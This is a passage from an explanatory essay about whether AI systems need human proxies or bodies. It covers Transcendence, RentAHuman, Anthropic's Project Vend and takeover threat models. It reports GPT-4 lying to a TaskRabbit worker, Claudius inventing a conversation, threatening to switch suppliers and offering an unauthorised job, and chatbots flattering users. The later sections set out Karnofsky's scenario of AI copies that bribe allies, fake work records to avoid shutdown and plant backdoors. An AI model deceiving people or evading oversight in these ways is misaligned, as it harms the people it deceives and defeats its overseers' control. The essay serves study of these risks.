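Prisco guesses that most viewers end up believing him. Westfahl thinks the film deliberately leaves the matter open, though he kept rooting for Will after every other character had turned on him. Paglen seems to have wanted this uncertainty. He wrote a draft for every character because, as he says in the Motion Picture Association's *A Silicon God*, "there's no real good guys or bad guys". In the Writers Guild of America's *Finding Transcendence*, he says the healings reminded him of the last time someone came to Earth and worked miracles, and of how the world responded.

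Even if Will meant well throughout, his patients could still object to the secrecy, just as they could if a surgeon secretly fitted an implant out of kindness. Nobody could check Will's intentions while it mattered. Even Evelyn, who knew him best, became sure of him only when it was too late. The rain makes the problem much larger, because people could stay away from Brightwood but couldn't avoid the rain.

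Baum, who works on global catastrophic risk, judges the ending by its consequences instead. The virus takes down the internet and perhaps all other electronics. He argues that killing Will was a mistake if this technology never comes back, because humanity loses its chance to spread into space and last far longer than it could on Earth. If it does come back, he thinks killing Will was right, because people would have time to think harder before they launched another AI.

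Baum's argument depends on his judgement that Will would probably have gone on improving the world. His evidence is that Will makes people healthier, stronger and at least as happy, and cleans up the environment. He leaves out Will's power to take over the people he heals. Including it might not change Baum's conclusion, because he gives so much weight to the distant future, but we have less reason to trust what a machine will do next if it has already used people without asking.

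### What stops him

The attack on Brightwood destroys much of Will's power supply and fatally wounds Evelyn. Bree, RIFT's leader, threatens to kill Max unless Will uploads the virus. Will has enough power left to heal Evelyn or upload the virus, but not both. Evelyn tells him that Max should not die because of what she and Will have done, and Will uploads the virus.

The shortage of power forces Will to choose, but he chooses out of attachment to Evelyn. He detected the virus as soon as she arrived, so he takes it knowingly. Bree's threat is also odd, because she believes that Will isn't human, and an inhuman machine would have had no reason to care about Max.

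Baum draws the bleaker lesson that Will completely controls the outcome and his enemies succeed only because he lets them. He warns that with a real AI, people might never get the chance to change their minds.

Westfahl objects that Will should have hidden a copy of himself off the internet once he learned about the virus. By then he had spread through the world's networked computers, which protected him against bombs, but copies that are all connected can catch the same infection. Something of him does survive by accident. Years earlier he had put copper mesh around the couple's garden to keep out phone signals, and at the end Max finds working particles there. (An open-topped fence of mesh would not really block the signals, as TV Tropes notes.)

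### A ship's mind in *Ancillary Justice*

In Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* (2013), an AI controls people's bodies without healing them. The narrator, Breq, used to be the *Justice of Toren*, an artificially intelligent warship of the Radch empire. The ship acts through ancillaries, the bodies of people the empire captured while conquering their planets. It keeps the bodies frozen until it needs them. Implants then connect each body to the ship and erase the person who lived in it. In one scene, a medic connects a newly thawed captive, and the ship feels her terror as its own.

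The captives made into ancillaries get nothing and lose everything, so there is no bargain to argue about. Will's patients appear to remain themselves when he isn't controlling them, which makes the harm to them smaller but also much easier to overlook. Anyone who meets an ancillary knows what it is, whereas Martin's friends couldn't know whether he or Will was speaking to them until they heard the voice.

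Leckie also describes in more detail what running many bodies at once would be like. One group of twenty, called One Esk, can patrol a town, guard a door and attend an officer at once, and the ship experiences all of it together. When an enemy jams the signals, each of the twenty can suddenly see only what is in front of its own eyes, and they become frightened and badly coordinated. Jamming weakens the ship but doesn't stop it, because each body holds enough of the mind to act alone. Later the ship is destroyed, and Breq, one ancillary out of thousands, goes on alone for nearly twenty years.

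The ship in Leckie's book reads its officers' heartbeats and moods through their implants, much as Will monitors Evelyn, and the officers are used to it. It also has a favourite, Lieutenant Awn. When the empire's ruler orders the ship to kill Awn, it obeys, then turns on the ruler. Attachment to one person also changes what a very powerful machine does in *Transcendence*, though there it ends a fight rather than starting one.

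### Could real particles do any of this?

The particles remove more of an AI's physical constraints than Ultron's sceptre does. Vice describes them as self-replicating assemblers that draw atoms from the ground to build and repair everything from solar cells to human bodies. A machine with them would need no factory, suppliers or repair crew. The AI expert Barney Pell wrote in 2014 that such self-organising particles "could quite possibly violate laws of physics".

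Michel Maharbiz, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the film's two scientific advisers, agrees. In Sloan Science and Film's *Transcendence*, he says the nanotechnology scenes break "tons of laws of thermodynamics" and singles out how fast the particles rebuild broken solar cells. As a rough calculation, suppose rebuilding one panel takes as much energy as it generates in a year, about 700 kilowatt-hours in a sunny desert. Rebuilding it in ten seconds would then take about 250 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station. A process a hundred times more efficient would still need 2.5 megawatts per panel, and much of that energy would end up as heat. A reader's comment under Westfahl's review says the film ignores waste heat, shortages of material and the problem of controlling so many particles at once.

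Maharbiz and the other adviser, José Carmena, also work on a real technology that sounds similar. *Neural Dust* (2013) proposed scattering thousands of free-floating sensors through the brain, each 10 to 100 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across. Each sensor would contain a crystal that turns ultrasound into electricity. Activity in nearby nerve cells would change how the crystal reflects the sound, and a device under the skull would read the echoes.

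The design uses ultrasound because radio waves deliver very little power to something so small. By the paper's calculation, a 100-micrometre sensor at a depth of two millimetres would receive about 500 microwatts from ultrasound, more than ten million times as much as the 40 picowatts it would receive from radio.

Working devices are bigger. *Next-generation probes, particles, and proteins for neural interfacing*, a 2017 review, reported that the demonstration version measured 800 micrometres and that shrinking it would make the signal harder to pick out from the noise. *StimDust* (Piech, Johnson et al., 2018), whose senior authors include both of the film's advisers, described a version that stimulates nerves and has a volume of 1.7 cubic millimetres, about 1,700 times that of a cube 100 micrometres wide. According to *Implantable Pulse Generators for Deep Brain Stimulation*, this version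 drew power from a hand-held ultrasound device through more than five centimetres of pig tissue, and activated the sciatic nerve, which runs down the leg, in rats.

*Wireless agents for brain recording and stimulation modalities* describes smaller chips, called neurograins, which are about 0.1 cubic millimetres in volume and can both record and stimulate brain activity. A coil worn over the skin powers them by radio. Each chip is still 650 micrometres wide, thousands of times the width of a typical nanoparticle.

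None of these devices can repair a wound, copy itself or travel in a raindrop. Someone has to implant them, and they stop working when the transmitter moves away. The review of pulse generators suggests that a future patient might wear the ultrasound transmitter in a baseball cap. If Will had used that technology, his hybrids could have ended his control by removing the transmitter.

Speaking through a patient would be even harder. Will would have to coordinate the patient's breath, vocal cords, tongue and lips many times a second, while current systems have trouble closing a hand around a cup. The upload that starts the plot is at least as far off. Carmena says he doesn't know whether uploading even a monkey's brain is possible. Maharbiz was amused that a vast mind escapes through a satellite link in 32 seconds, when he can't download a YouTube clip in that time.

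### How AI researchers used the film

The film lost money, and most critics disliked it, but several researchers used it to discuss AI seriously. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, reviewed it for the *Huffington Post* in April 2014. His title was about enjoying his own execution, a reference to the film's opening, in which RIFT murders AI researchers. He called some of the film's technology "a non-starter" but thought superhuman AI quite possible, and he urged his colleagues to take seriously the idea that their research might succeed.

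Two days later, Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek gave a broader warning in The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". They thought a machine might repeatedly improve its own design until it far surpassed people, although this might not happen as it does in the film. They argued that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on whether anyone can control it.

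Their examples of what such a machine might do included outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, manipulating leaders and developing weapons that people can't understand. Will outsmarts the markets before he heals anyone. Trading and persuasion need only a connection and people at the other end, and only the weapons clearly require someone to build something. The warning therefore doesn't depend on the nanoparticles, so Pell's criticism of them doesn't weaken it.

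Other researchers were less worried. Miller (2014), in *Transcendence*, wrote that AI was at best decades away from being "ethically interesting". That estimate now looks wrong, since eleven years later Sharrock and colleagues were testing whether an AI controlling a robot would leak a confidential document.

The four scientists complained mainly that hardly anyone was preparing for AI. They wrote that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, humanity would not simply promise to leave the lights on, yet it was doing more or less that with AI. They could name only four non-profit institutes that did serious research on the problem.

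Baum thought films might help, because people tend to underestimate dangers that have never happened until something makes them easy to picture. But he thought people may then overestimate the danger because they fear the unfamiliar, so he wanted films to portray the risks accurately. *Transcendence* makes it easy to picture a machine taking people over with particles in the rain, but viewers are much less likely to notice that for two years Will needed only money and Evelyn.

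## Do people carry out tasks for AI systems today?

People do carry out tasks for AI systems, but on a much smaller scale than the publicity of 2026 suggested, and another person is usually behind the request. Real AI agents have asked for things like a restocked fridge or a cold Pepsi for a man in Barcelona, which is much less than Will Caster asked of Evelyn.

### The CAPTCHA test of 2023

The best-known case dates from before GPT-4's release in March 2023, when OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to test whether it could gather resources and copy itself without help. In one test, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking,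 whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

The model couldn't use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its steps. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who read ARC's account of the test, concluded that the researchers had given the model many more hints and directions than OpenAI's short summary implied. ARC also found the model ineffective at the larger job of copying itself and gathering resources.

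The test is good evidence that a 2023 model could write a plausible lie to a stranger. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model could have found and managed that stranger alone. The test is now mainly of historical interest because today's agents operate browsers themselves and get through many CAPTCHAs without help. Since February 2026, there has also been a website meant to let agents hire people.

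### How an AI agent hires a person

Software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Liteplo says AI agents wrote the whole site, retrying each task until it worked, according to heise online's *Rent a human*.

People sign up by listing their skills, location and price. An agent reaches the site through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools, or through an ordinary programming interface. The agent can search the profiles, choose someone and message them directly, or it can advertise a job, which the site calls a bounty, and wait for people to apply.

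The platform holds the customer's money in escrow until the customer approves the work. The worker does the job and sends proof, often a photograph. The agent or its owner checks the proof and releases the money, which the worker can receive in a cryptocurrency wallet, through the payment company Stripe or as credit on the site.

Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI agent needs a user's card details or login to hire someone through an ordinary freelance site. The agent is then spending its user's money, and somebody has to set this up, even if that person never sees the advertisement the agent writes.

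Few AI agents use their tools to hire people. *How are AI agents used* (Stein, 2026) monitored 177,436 publicly available MCP tools and found that software development accounted for 90% of downloads. But tools that change something, such as by sending an email or making a payment, rather than only reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65% of total use in the 16 months to February 2026. An agent that can email strangers and pay them already has almost everything it needs to hire one.

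### Many profiles and little work

RentAHuman's most impressive figure is its number of worker sign-ups, which it reported as 539,000 within two weeks of its launch. By July the total was 776,000, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary. In early December the site's home page listed just over 787,000 profiles, so growth had almost stopped.

Many of those profiles may not belong to separate people. *The AI story that was too good to be true* (Artificial Studio, 2026) summarises an investigation that the German newspaper Die Zeit made in the site's first weeks. Christopher Helm, a researcher in business informatics, discovered that anyone could read the site's internal data without a password. He downloaded 500,000 profiles and found that more than 400,000 were duplicates. Every profile showed zero bookings. Helm also contacted hundreds of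 users, and none had ever received a job. Some had paid $10 a month for a "verification" service that promised to show them to agents more often.

Artificial Studio uses the story to advertise its AI tools, so its summary isn't neutral. But another leak also suggests the site had far fewer users than profiles. PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails* reports that a badly configured database exposed 187,714 email addresses in March.

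It is harder to believe that the total was zero jobs. Semafor reported in February that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. The booking counter may have missed work that people found through advertisements, or payments that they arranged elsewhere. Three people who said a bot called Memeothy had hired them told Die Zeit that they had approached the bot themselves and dealt with it on X. Memeothy took more than a week to reply to the newspaper, which suggests that a person was answering.

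Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, tried to earn money on the site for two days and made nothing. He first asked for $20 an hour, well below the default rate of $50, but no agent contacted him, according to Futurism's *Boss Moves*. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* says he got no offers at $5 an hour either.

He then applied for jobs himself. One customer offered $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it, but never replied to his application. Next, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to take flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. Finally, he took a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. His contact changed the meeting place while he was in a taxi, then told him the flyers weren't ready. All three jobs were advertising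 for AI start-ups.

One reporter's two days on the site, in its second week, can't show what usually happens there. Still, Adi's behaviour shows a strength and a weakness of proxies. An agent can nag with almost no effort, but Rogers found the messages unpleasant and could ignore them. The Debrief's *AI meatspace* reports that an engineer who searched the site did slightly better, finding "a few legit things" among a lot of spam.

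### What 303 job advertisements show

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) was the first systematic study of the site. On 20 February, the researchers downloaded all 303 publicly visible advertisements, which covered the site's first two weeks.

RentAHuman's home page was then reporting 12,049 bounties, and Semafor had written of more than 11,000 job ads. The study's data show that the home page number was inflated because it counted places rather than advertisements. The 303 advertisements in the study offered exactly 12,049 places, since one advertisement can offer hundreds, for example to people who will each follow the same social media account. The study gives conflicting figures for how many places workers had filled, but all are below 3%. People were keen to work, with a median of 29 applications per advertisement.

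The median price was $25 per worker. About nine in ten advertisements allowed remote work, even though the site offers to give AI a body. An account called Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for a 3D design of a robot shell, with camera holes and screw positions, and explained, "I need a body." Mehta and Deshkumar think an AI probably wrote the posting, though it may equally have been somebody's joke. If an AI did write it, it tried to hire a proxy to help it get a built body, as in *The Invisible Boy*.

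To look for abuse, both researchers read every advertisement separately and marked those with a security risk. Their agreement was strong, at 0.86 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They then sorted the risky advertisements into six groups:

- opening online accounts in bulk
- standing in for somebody else at work or in job interviews
- gathering information about places or people
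- faking popularity on social media
- getting past login checks
- exploiting rewards for referring new customers

The total is uncertain because the six groups add up to 35 advertisements (12% of the sample), while another part of the study gives a total of 51 (17%).

Some of those advertisements are clearly attempted fraud, such as one for a person to pose as a software engineer in interviews and daily meetings. The 12 in the largest group, information gathering, are less clearly harmful. They include a request for photographs of a glacier and several for people to call a public library and ask about its opening hours. The researchers correctly point out that the same method could be used to check when a guard goes home, but these calls put the library in no danger. The researchers also marked the Pepsi delivery as a security risk.

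Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple filters, including one that looks for requests to open accounts. Together the filters caught every risky advertisement, with one false alarm. The researchers wrote the filters after reading the advertisements, so this result probably overstates how well they would work on new ones. Still, it shows that RentAHuman could have caught the crudest risky advertisements with little effort, and that at the time it apparently wasn't trying to.

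### Did an AI write the advertisement?

The data can't show whether a human or an AI posted a job. The site gives each advertiser an identifier that records how the account connected. By this measure, 204 advertisements came through the website, 52 through the programming interface and 47 through MCP. But a person can write a short script that uses the programming interface, or approve every step taken through an MCP connection. An AI agent can also use an ordinary browser, and its advertisements would then be counted among the 204. The site's own label for the type of advertiser doesn't help, because it was "human" for 300 of the 303 advertisements, including all those that came through the programming interface or MCP.

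The researchers looked for signs of automation among the 99 advertisements that did not come through the website. One account had posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. Others reused nearly identical titles, or asked workers to send their results to a web address where software would collect them. These are good signs that software was involved, but a simple program without AI could do all of this. One account used the display name "Claude", but that doesn't prove an AI was involved either.

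Some of the collection addresses suggest that nobody was checking. They used a number that means "this same machine" on any computer, so a worker who followed the instructions would have sent the report to their own computer.

### RentAHuman by the end of 2026

A later audit found more advertisements but left the same question open. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, 980 from RentAHuman and one from its rival Human Pages. Customers had already cancelled 531 of them.

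The audit found 779 requests for work after excluding promotions and people offering their own services. The site labelled the customer as human in 676 of these requests and as an agent or bot in 72. Nobody verifies the labels, but if they are roughly right, agents posted about one in eleven jobs on a marketplace created for them.

Of the jobs with an agent or bot label, 75% required physical action, compared with 45% of those with the human label. This difference would be expected if agents hire people mainly for what software can't do. But the 72 jobs came from only 20 advertiser names, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis for a better study to test. The audit covered only what the listings asked for, so it can't show whether anyone did the work or got paid.

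RentAHuman has shifted towards human customers. In March its home page still read "AI can't touch grass. You can.", as quoted in Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026). The December page still offers to give an AI a body, but it also advertises sign-holding campaigns, design comparisons and tests of new apps, and customers can choose a worker themselves or let their agent choose. The page gives no count of completed jobs.

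Artificial Studio concluded in March that the founders only wanted to drive up the price of the web address and sell it. Liteplo had written that it might become the most profitable domain trade of the decade. But the company has since joined the start-up programme Y Combinator, and it was still operating nine months later. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* lists a team of three and says the company now collects data for AI and robotics firms, including recordings of people doing household chores. It also mentions a trial of an AI-managed laundromat but gives no results. Liteplo's profile there claims $20,000 of monthly revenue within two weeks of launch. Verification fees from about 2,000 workers would have been enough to produce that revenue, so the figure isn't evidence that agents were hiring.

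If robots learn from the recordings, people will have been paid to help reduce the need for human workers. Some robots also need live human help. International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (2026) describes Aktoria Robotics, a San Francisco start-up whose remote operators help robots finish jobs they can't yet do alone.

### Shops with an AI manager

The strongest evidence that people work under an AI's direction comes from a few small businesses, because the organisers watched what both the AI and the workers did. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers and answered customers' messages. Employees of Andon Labs, the company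 behind Butter-Bench, restocked the fridge when Claudius asked them to, for an hourly fee. They also secretly acted as its wholesaler.

Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to pay into an account that didn't exist. The restocking worked because people had agreed in advance to do it.

In one of its failures, Claudius wrote as if it had a body. At the end of March 2025, it described a conversation about restocking with someone at Andon Labs who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that it couldn't, it sent alarmed messages to Anthropic's security team. It had probably started writing as a human shopkeeper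 would, since most shopkeepers in its training data were human.

Newer models did better in the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, and the business mostly made a profit. But Claudius still handled hiring badly. After a staff member reported shoplifting, it offered them a security guard job at $10 an hour, even though that is below California's minimum wage and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

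In 2026, Andon Labs leased a shop in San Francisco and put an AI agent called Luna in charge, with a budget and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the goods, found contractors to fit out the shop, and hired staff after interviewing them by phone. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. At a café the company opened in Stockholm, baristas make the coffee and another agent, Mona, orders the supplies. The Associated Press reported that Mona had bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

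These projects show that current models can give people sensible instructions for weeks at a time, though they also give some foolish ones. The projects are weak evidence that an AI could build up a workforce unaided, because Andon Labs provided the money, the lease and the legal employer, and could step in at any time.

Workers don't necessarily mind having an AI in charge, either. For *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues set up a workplace inside the video game Minecraft. People with an AI manager tolerated lower pay without losing motivation. Work in a game is an imperfect guide to a real job, where people need their pay for expenses like rent.

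### People who speak a program's words

A person can also act as a program's voice and face. Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, psychologists at the London School of Economics, tested this in *A truly human interface* (2015). They used the term echoborg for a person who speaks only a chatbot's words. The echoborg sat face to face with a participant. A researcher typed the participant's words into the chatbot and passed its answers to the echoborg's earpiece, and the echoborg repeated them at once. Isabella in *Her*, by contrast, never speaks for Samantha.

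In the first experiment, participants knew that they might be talking to a machine and had to judge whether they were. They rated the chatbot as more humanlike when it spoke through an echoborg than when it used text on a screen, but it was no more likely to pass as human. In the third experiment, nobody told participants that a chatbot was involved. The vast majority of those who met an echoborg did not notice anything robotic about the conversation, whereas people who used the text version often did.

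This is the most carefully controlled evidence in the section, but it covers the narrowest question. The chatbots of 2015 often gave irrelevant answers, yet when a person spoke those answers, listeners looked for an explanation other than a chatbot. A modern model would make far fewer such mistakes. But the echoborgs were collaborators who had agreed to repeat whatever they heard, so the experiments don't show how a program might recruit one.

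### People who spread a chatbot's persona

In 2025 some users began doing unpaid work for chatbot characters. Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a pattern she found in many public posts, mostly from the spring of that year onwards. After long conversations, often with OpenAI's GPT-4o, users came to believe that a conscious being had awoken in the chatbot. The character usually had a name and talked about spirals and awakening. Users then posted its manifestos, started websites or forums for it, and shared prompts to bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots. Some carried messages between two AIs.

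These users fit the definition of a proxy who acts from belief. Lopez compares the characters to parasites, which spread without planning to. The characters can spread even if the model has no goal of its own, because a chatbot that flatters its user and speaks of a shared mission will produce more posts than one that doesn't, and other people will copy the prompts that work best.

The evidence shows that such posts exist, but it is weak on almost every other point. Lopez chose the cases from what people had made public, so nobody can tell from them how common the pattern is. Chatbots wrote many of the posts, which makes it hard to know what the users believed or how much they had asked for. Nearly everything the users did was also online, and posting a manifesto takes much less commitment than driving across a city with a package.

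### Who is responsible if the worker doesn't know the purpose?

If a doctor poisons a medicine and an unsuspecting nurse gives it to a patient, the law treats the nurse as an innocent agent and the doctor as the killer. Krook applies the same principle to people who take jobs from AI agents, so a worker's guilt depends largely on what the worker knew. Someone who photographs a back door for $10, without knowing that a burglar wants the picture, has probably committed no crime.

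Blame would normally fall on whoever arranged the job. A person who told an AI agent to prepare a burglary would still be to blame, because the agent is only the means. Blame is harder to assign when a user asks for something lawful and the agent chooses a crime as a way of doing it. The user did not intend the crime, the company that built the agent may not have foreseen it, and the agent is not a legal person that can have a guilty mind. Krook calls this a responsibility gap. Assigning blame is harder still if the user is anonymous, or if several agents pass instructions along before one of them hires somebody.

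A court has already heard a case close to this problem. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot companion about his plan, and it had replied "That's very wise." The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. In English law, a friend who said the same could be guilty of assisting the crime, since even slight encouragement can be enough, but a chatbot could not. Chail knew what he was doing, though, so there was no doubt that he should go to prison.

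The gap is probably narrower than it appears. JURIST notes that criminal liability can rest on recklessness as well as intent, and civil liability on what someone should have foreseen. With each public report of agents exceeding their instructions, users who give an agent a credit card and a vague aim will find it harder to claim they couldn't have foreseen the result. Krook would go further and make both users and workers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. This seems fairer to users than to workers, who see only the last instruction in the chain.

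JURIST gives an example that would test any such rule. A user tells an agent to find out everything about a person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when somebody leaves a certain building, another to photograph a second address in the afternoon, and a third to check which car is parked outside a house at night. Each errand looks harmless, and only the agent and its user see the results together. The case is hypothetical, but one advertisement that Mehta and Deshkumar collected asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them.

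Unpaid wages are a much more likely dispute. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, then followed it and sent proof. The customer never accepted the application, so no payment was due and the customer got the follow for free. JURIST points out that it isn't clear whom a worker could sue, because the contract might be with the agent's developer, the owner of the account or the platform. Andon Labs avoided this question by employing Luna's staff itself.

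Workers are also much easier to trace than customers. In YeckehZaare's audit, 31% of the requests for work required some proof of the worker's identity, but nobody checked even the label that showed whether the customer was human. If a job turned out to be part of a crime, the police could probably find the worker long before they found the customer.

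## Does a dangerous AI need a body, and for how long would it need people?

A capable enough AI could do enormous damage without a body, but no AI in 2026 could outlast the people who run its power stations and make its chips. An intermediate possibility is that an AI could hold power over people who are still alive and doing that work.

Much of the dispute about bodiless AI comes from mixing up these three thresholds. Doing great harm may take only one act, and a machine that has no goals beyond that act doesn't need to plan for what follows. Ultron attempts this when he goes after the nuclear launch codes. Holding power requires people to keep obeying. The machine has to stop them from switching it off, but it can leave the mining, farming and repairs to them. Self-sufficiency, or surviving without people, requires machines to do all that work.

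People who say that an AI needs only an internet connection usually mean that a connection is enough for it to do harm or gain power. That can be true even if the AI would still need people to mend the power lines for it to survive.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, thought AIs might keep firm control of the world while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. But they would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would not survive either. Their dependence on humans would therefore deter them from killing everyone only if they wanted to survive.

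### Is an internet connection enough?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, argues in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals needs "no robotic body, merely an internet connection". It notes that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. It gives the same examples as four scientists did in their 2014 response to *Transcendence*, such as beating the financial markets and manipulating leaders. It adds that even if robots were impossible to build, a very rich and clever AI could get people to work for it unknowingly by paying or tricking them.

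The tiger comparison is weaker than it looks, because people control tigers with fences and rifles, which they needed hands to make. But it also understates what an AI could do, because an AI could hire people to guard other people, which we can't do with tigers.

Two older works shaped much of this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that a machine far smarter than people could get its first physical tools through people and services it reached online. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), listed "cognitive superpowers" that such a machine might have, including hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning, and designing weapons or better AI. In some scenarios of this kind, people in a laboratory make something for the AI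 without understanding its purpose.

Both works assume a machine that vastly outthinks everyone. Holden Karnofsky dropped that assumption in his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagined an AI that could do only what a skilled person can do working from home, and asked how many copies its makers could run.

The answer depends on how much less it costs to run a copy of a model than to train the model, which happens only once. Karnofsky, using figures from an earlier report by Cotra, calculated that the computers used to train the first such AI, in about 2036, could then run several hundred million copies for a year each, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent computers to run more copies.

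He then described how these copies might avoid being switched off. They could recruit human allies through bribery, threats, lies or honest promises of good treatment later. An ally could rent a building and fill it with servers, which the police would see only as a person's legal property. Or the copies could stay where they were and fake their work records so that their owners thought they were earning profits. Once they had a safe site, they could commission factories, build robots, and persuade manufacturers to leave hidden ways into other people's machines.

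Karnofsky compares AIs without bodies to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Few people would find it reassuring that the attackers couldn't touch anything. The comparison is a good one, but its most important assumption is that the attackers are all on the same side. If half of the AIs worked loyally for their owners, neither side would have the advantage of numbers. Karnofsky says openly that he is assuming the AIs coordinate against humanity and is leaving their reasons for later.

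His safe site also has factories and robots. So even on this account, an AI needs machines that can do physical work to win a lasting victory, though at the start it can rely on people to do that work.

The same picture appears in descriptions of what AI companies hope to build. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a "powerful AI" that has no body but can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, order materials and give people directions. He was mostly explaining how such a system might cure diseases, but a hostile system could use the same connections.

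### Time and resistance

Amodei's essay also lists things that intelligence can't speed up. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, some experiments can't start until others have finished, and people and laws cause delays. This physical-world bottleneck applies to a hostile AI as much as to a helpful one.

Learning may be slow for a similar reason. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan tells Cotra that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want a system tested on them while it still makes mistakes. The problem would be severe for an AI planning a takeover, because it would have little chance to practise.

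One reply is that a large population of AIs could run thousands of experiments at once, use simulations where they are accurate enough, and learn more from each result. That would help a lot with designing a motor, but much less with finding out whether it lasts five years. Another is that a machine could wait, as Godwin suggested in discussing Ultron. But AI companies currently replace their models within months, so an AI that waited would have to get its successors to share its aims or find somewhere safe to run.

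Delay matters most when an AI has to build something. Stealing a password or persuading an official can take an afternoon. So the objection that an AI would need too much time is strong against self-sufficiency, fairly strong against a takeover that needs an arsenal, and weak against harm done with existing equipment.

The other common objection is that people would notice and fight back, first by turning off the power. Karnofsky accepts that this would hinder hostile AIs but doubts it would stop a large population of them. He expects warning signs, and compares them to those before a revolution, when people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. He also argues that rival companies' AIs would fail to keep one another in check if they had more in common with each other than with their owners.

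That point is hard to settle by argument because it depends on how AIs from different makers would behave. His account is less convincing about the human allies. If a plan needs many people who know its purpose, any of them could reveal it. If each of 100 allies independently had a 1% chance of going to the police, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Workers who don't know the purpose can't reveal it, so deceiving workers is safer for the machine than recruiting knowing allies. But deceived workers are also harder to direct when something goes wrong, and the agents that hired people in 2026 had trouble even with simple tasks involving flyers and napkins.

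### RAND's study of extinction

The objection about losing the workforce applies most directly to human extinction, which RAND, an American research organisation, studied in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would want to.

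The team judged nuclear weapons the least likely means of killing everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive, because humans are so numerous and spread out. Disease was harder to rule out. A plague that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought an AI might in principle create a deadlier plague, but it would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but secretly making far stronger greenhouse gases on an industrial scale could.

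The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to stay hidden for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people once society began to collapse

An AI that lacked any one of them would fail. The last two are in tension, because the AI needs human help to begin but has to finish without it. Hunting down the last survivors would take years of work after the power stations had lost their staff.

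The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that a superintelligence need not limit itself to the three methods a RAND team had thought of. Its main point was that conquerors usually take power without killing everybody. The Netherlands, with some nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that had gained control in this way could take as long as it liked over anything else it wanted to do.

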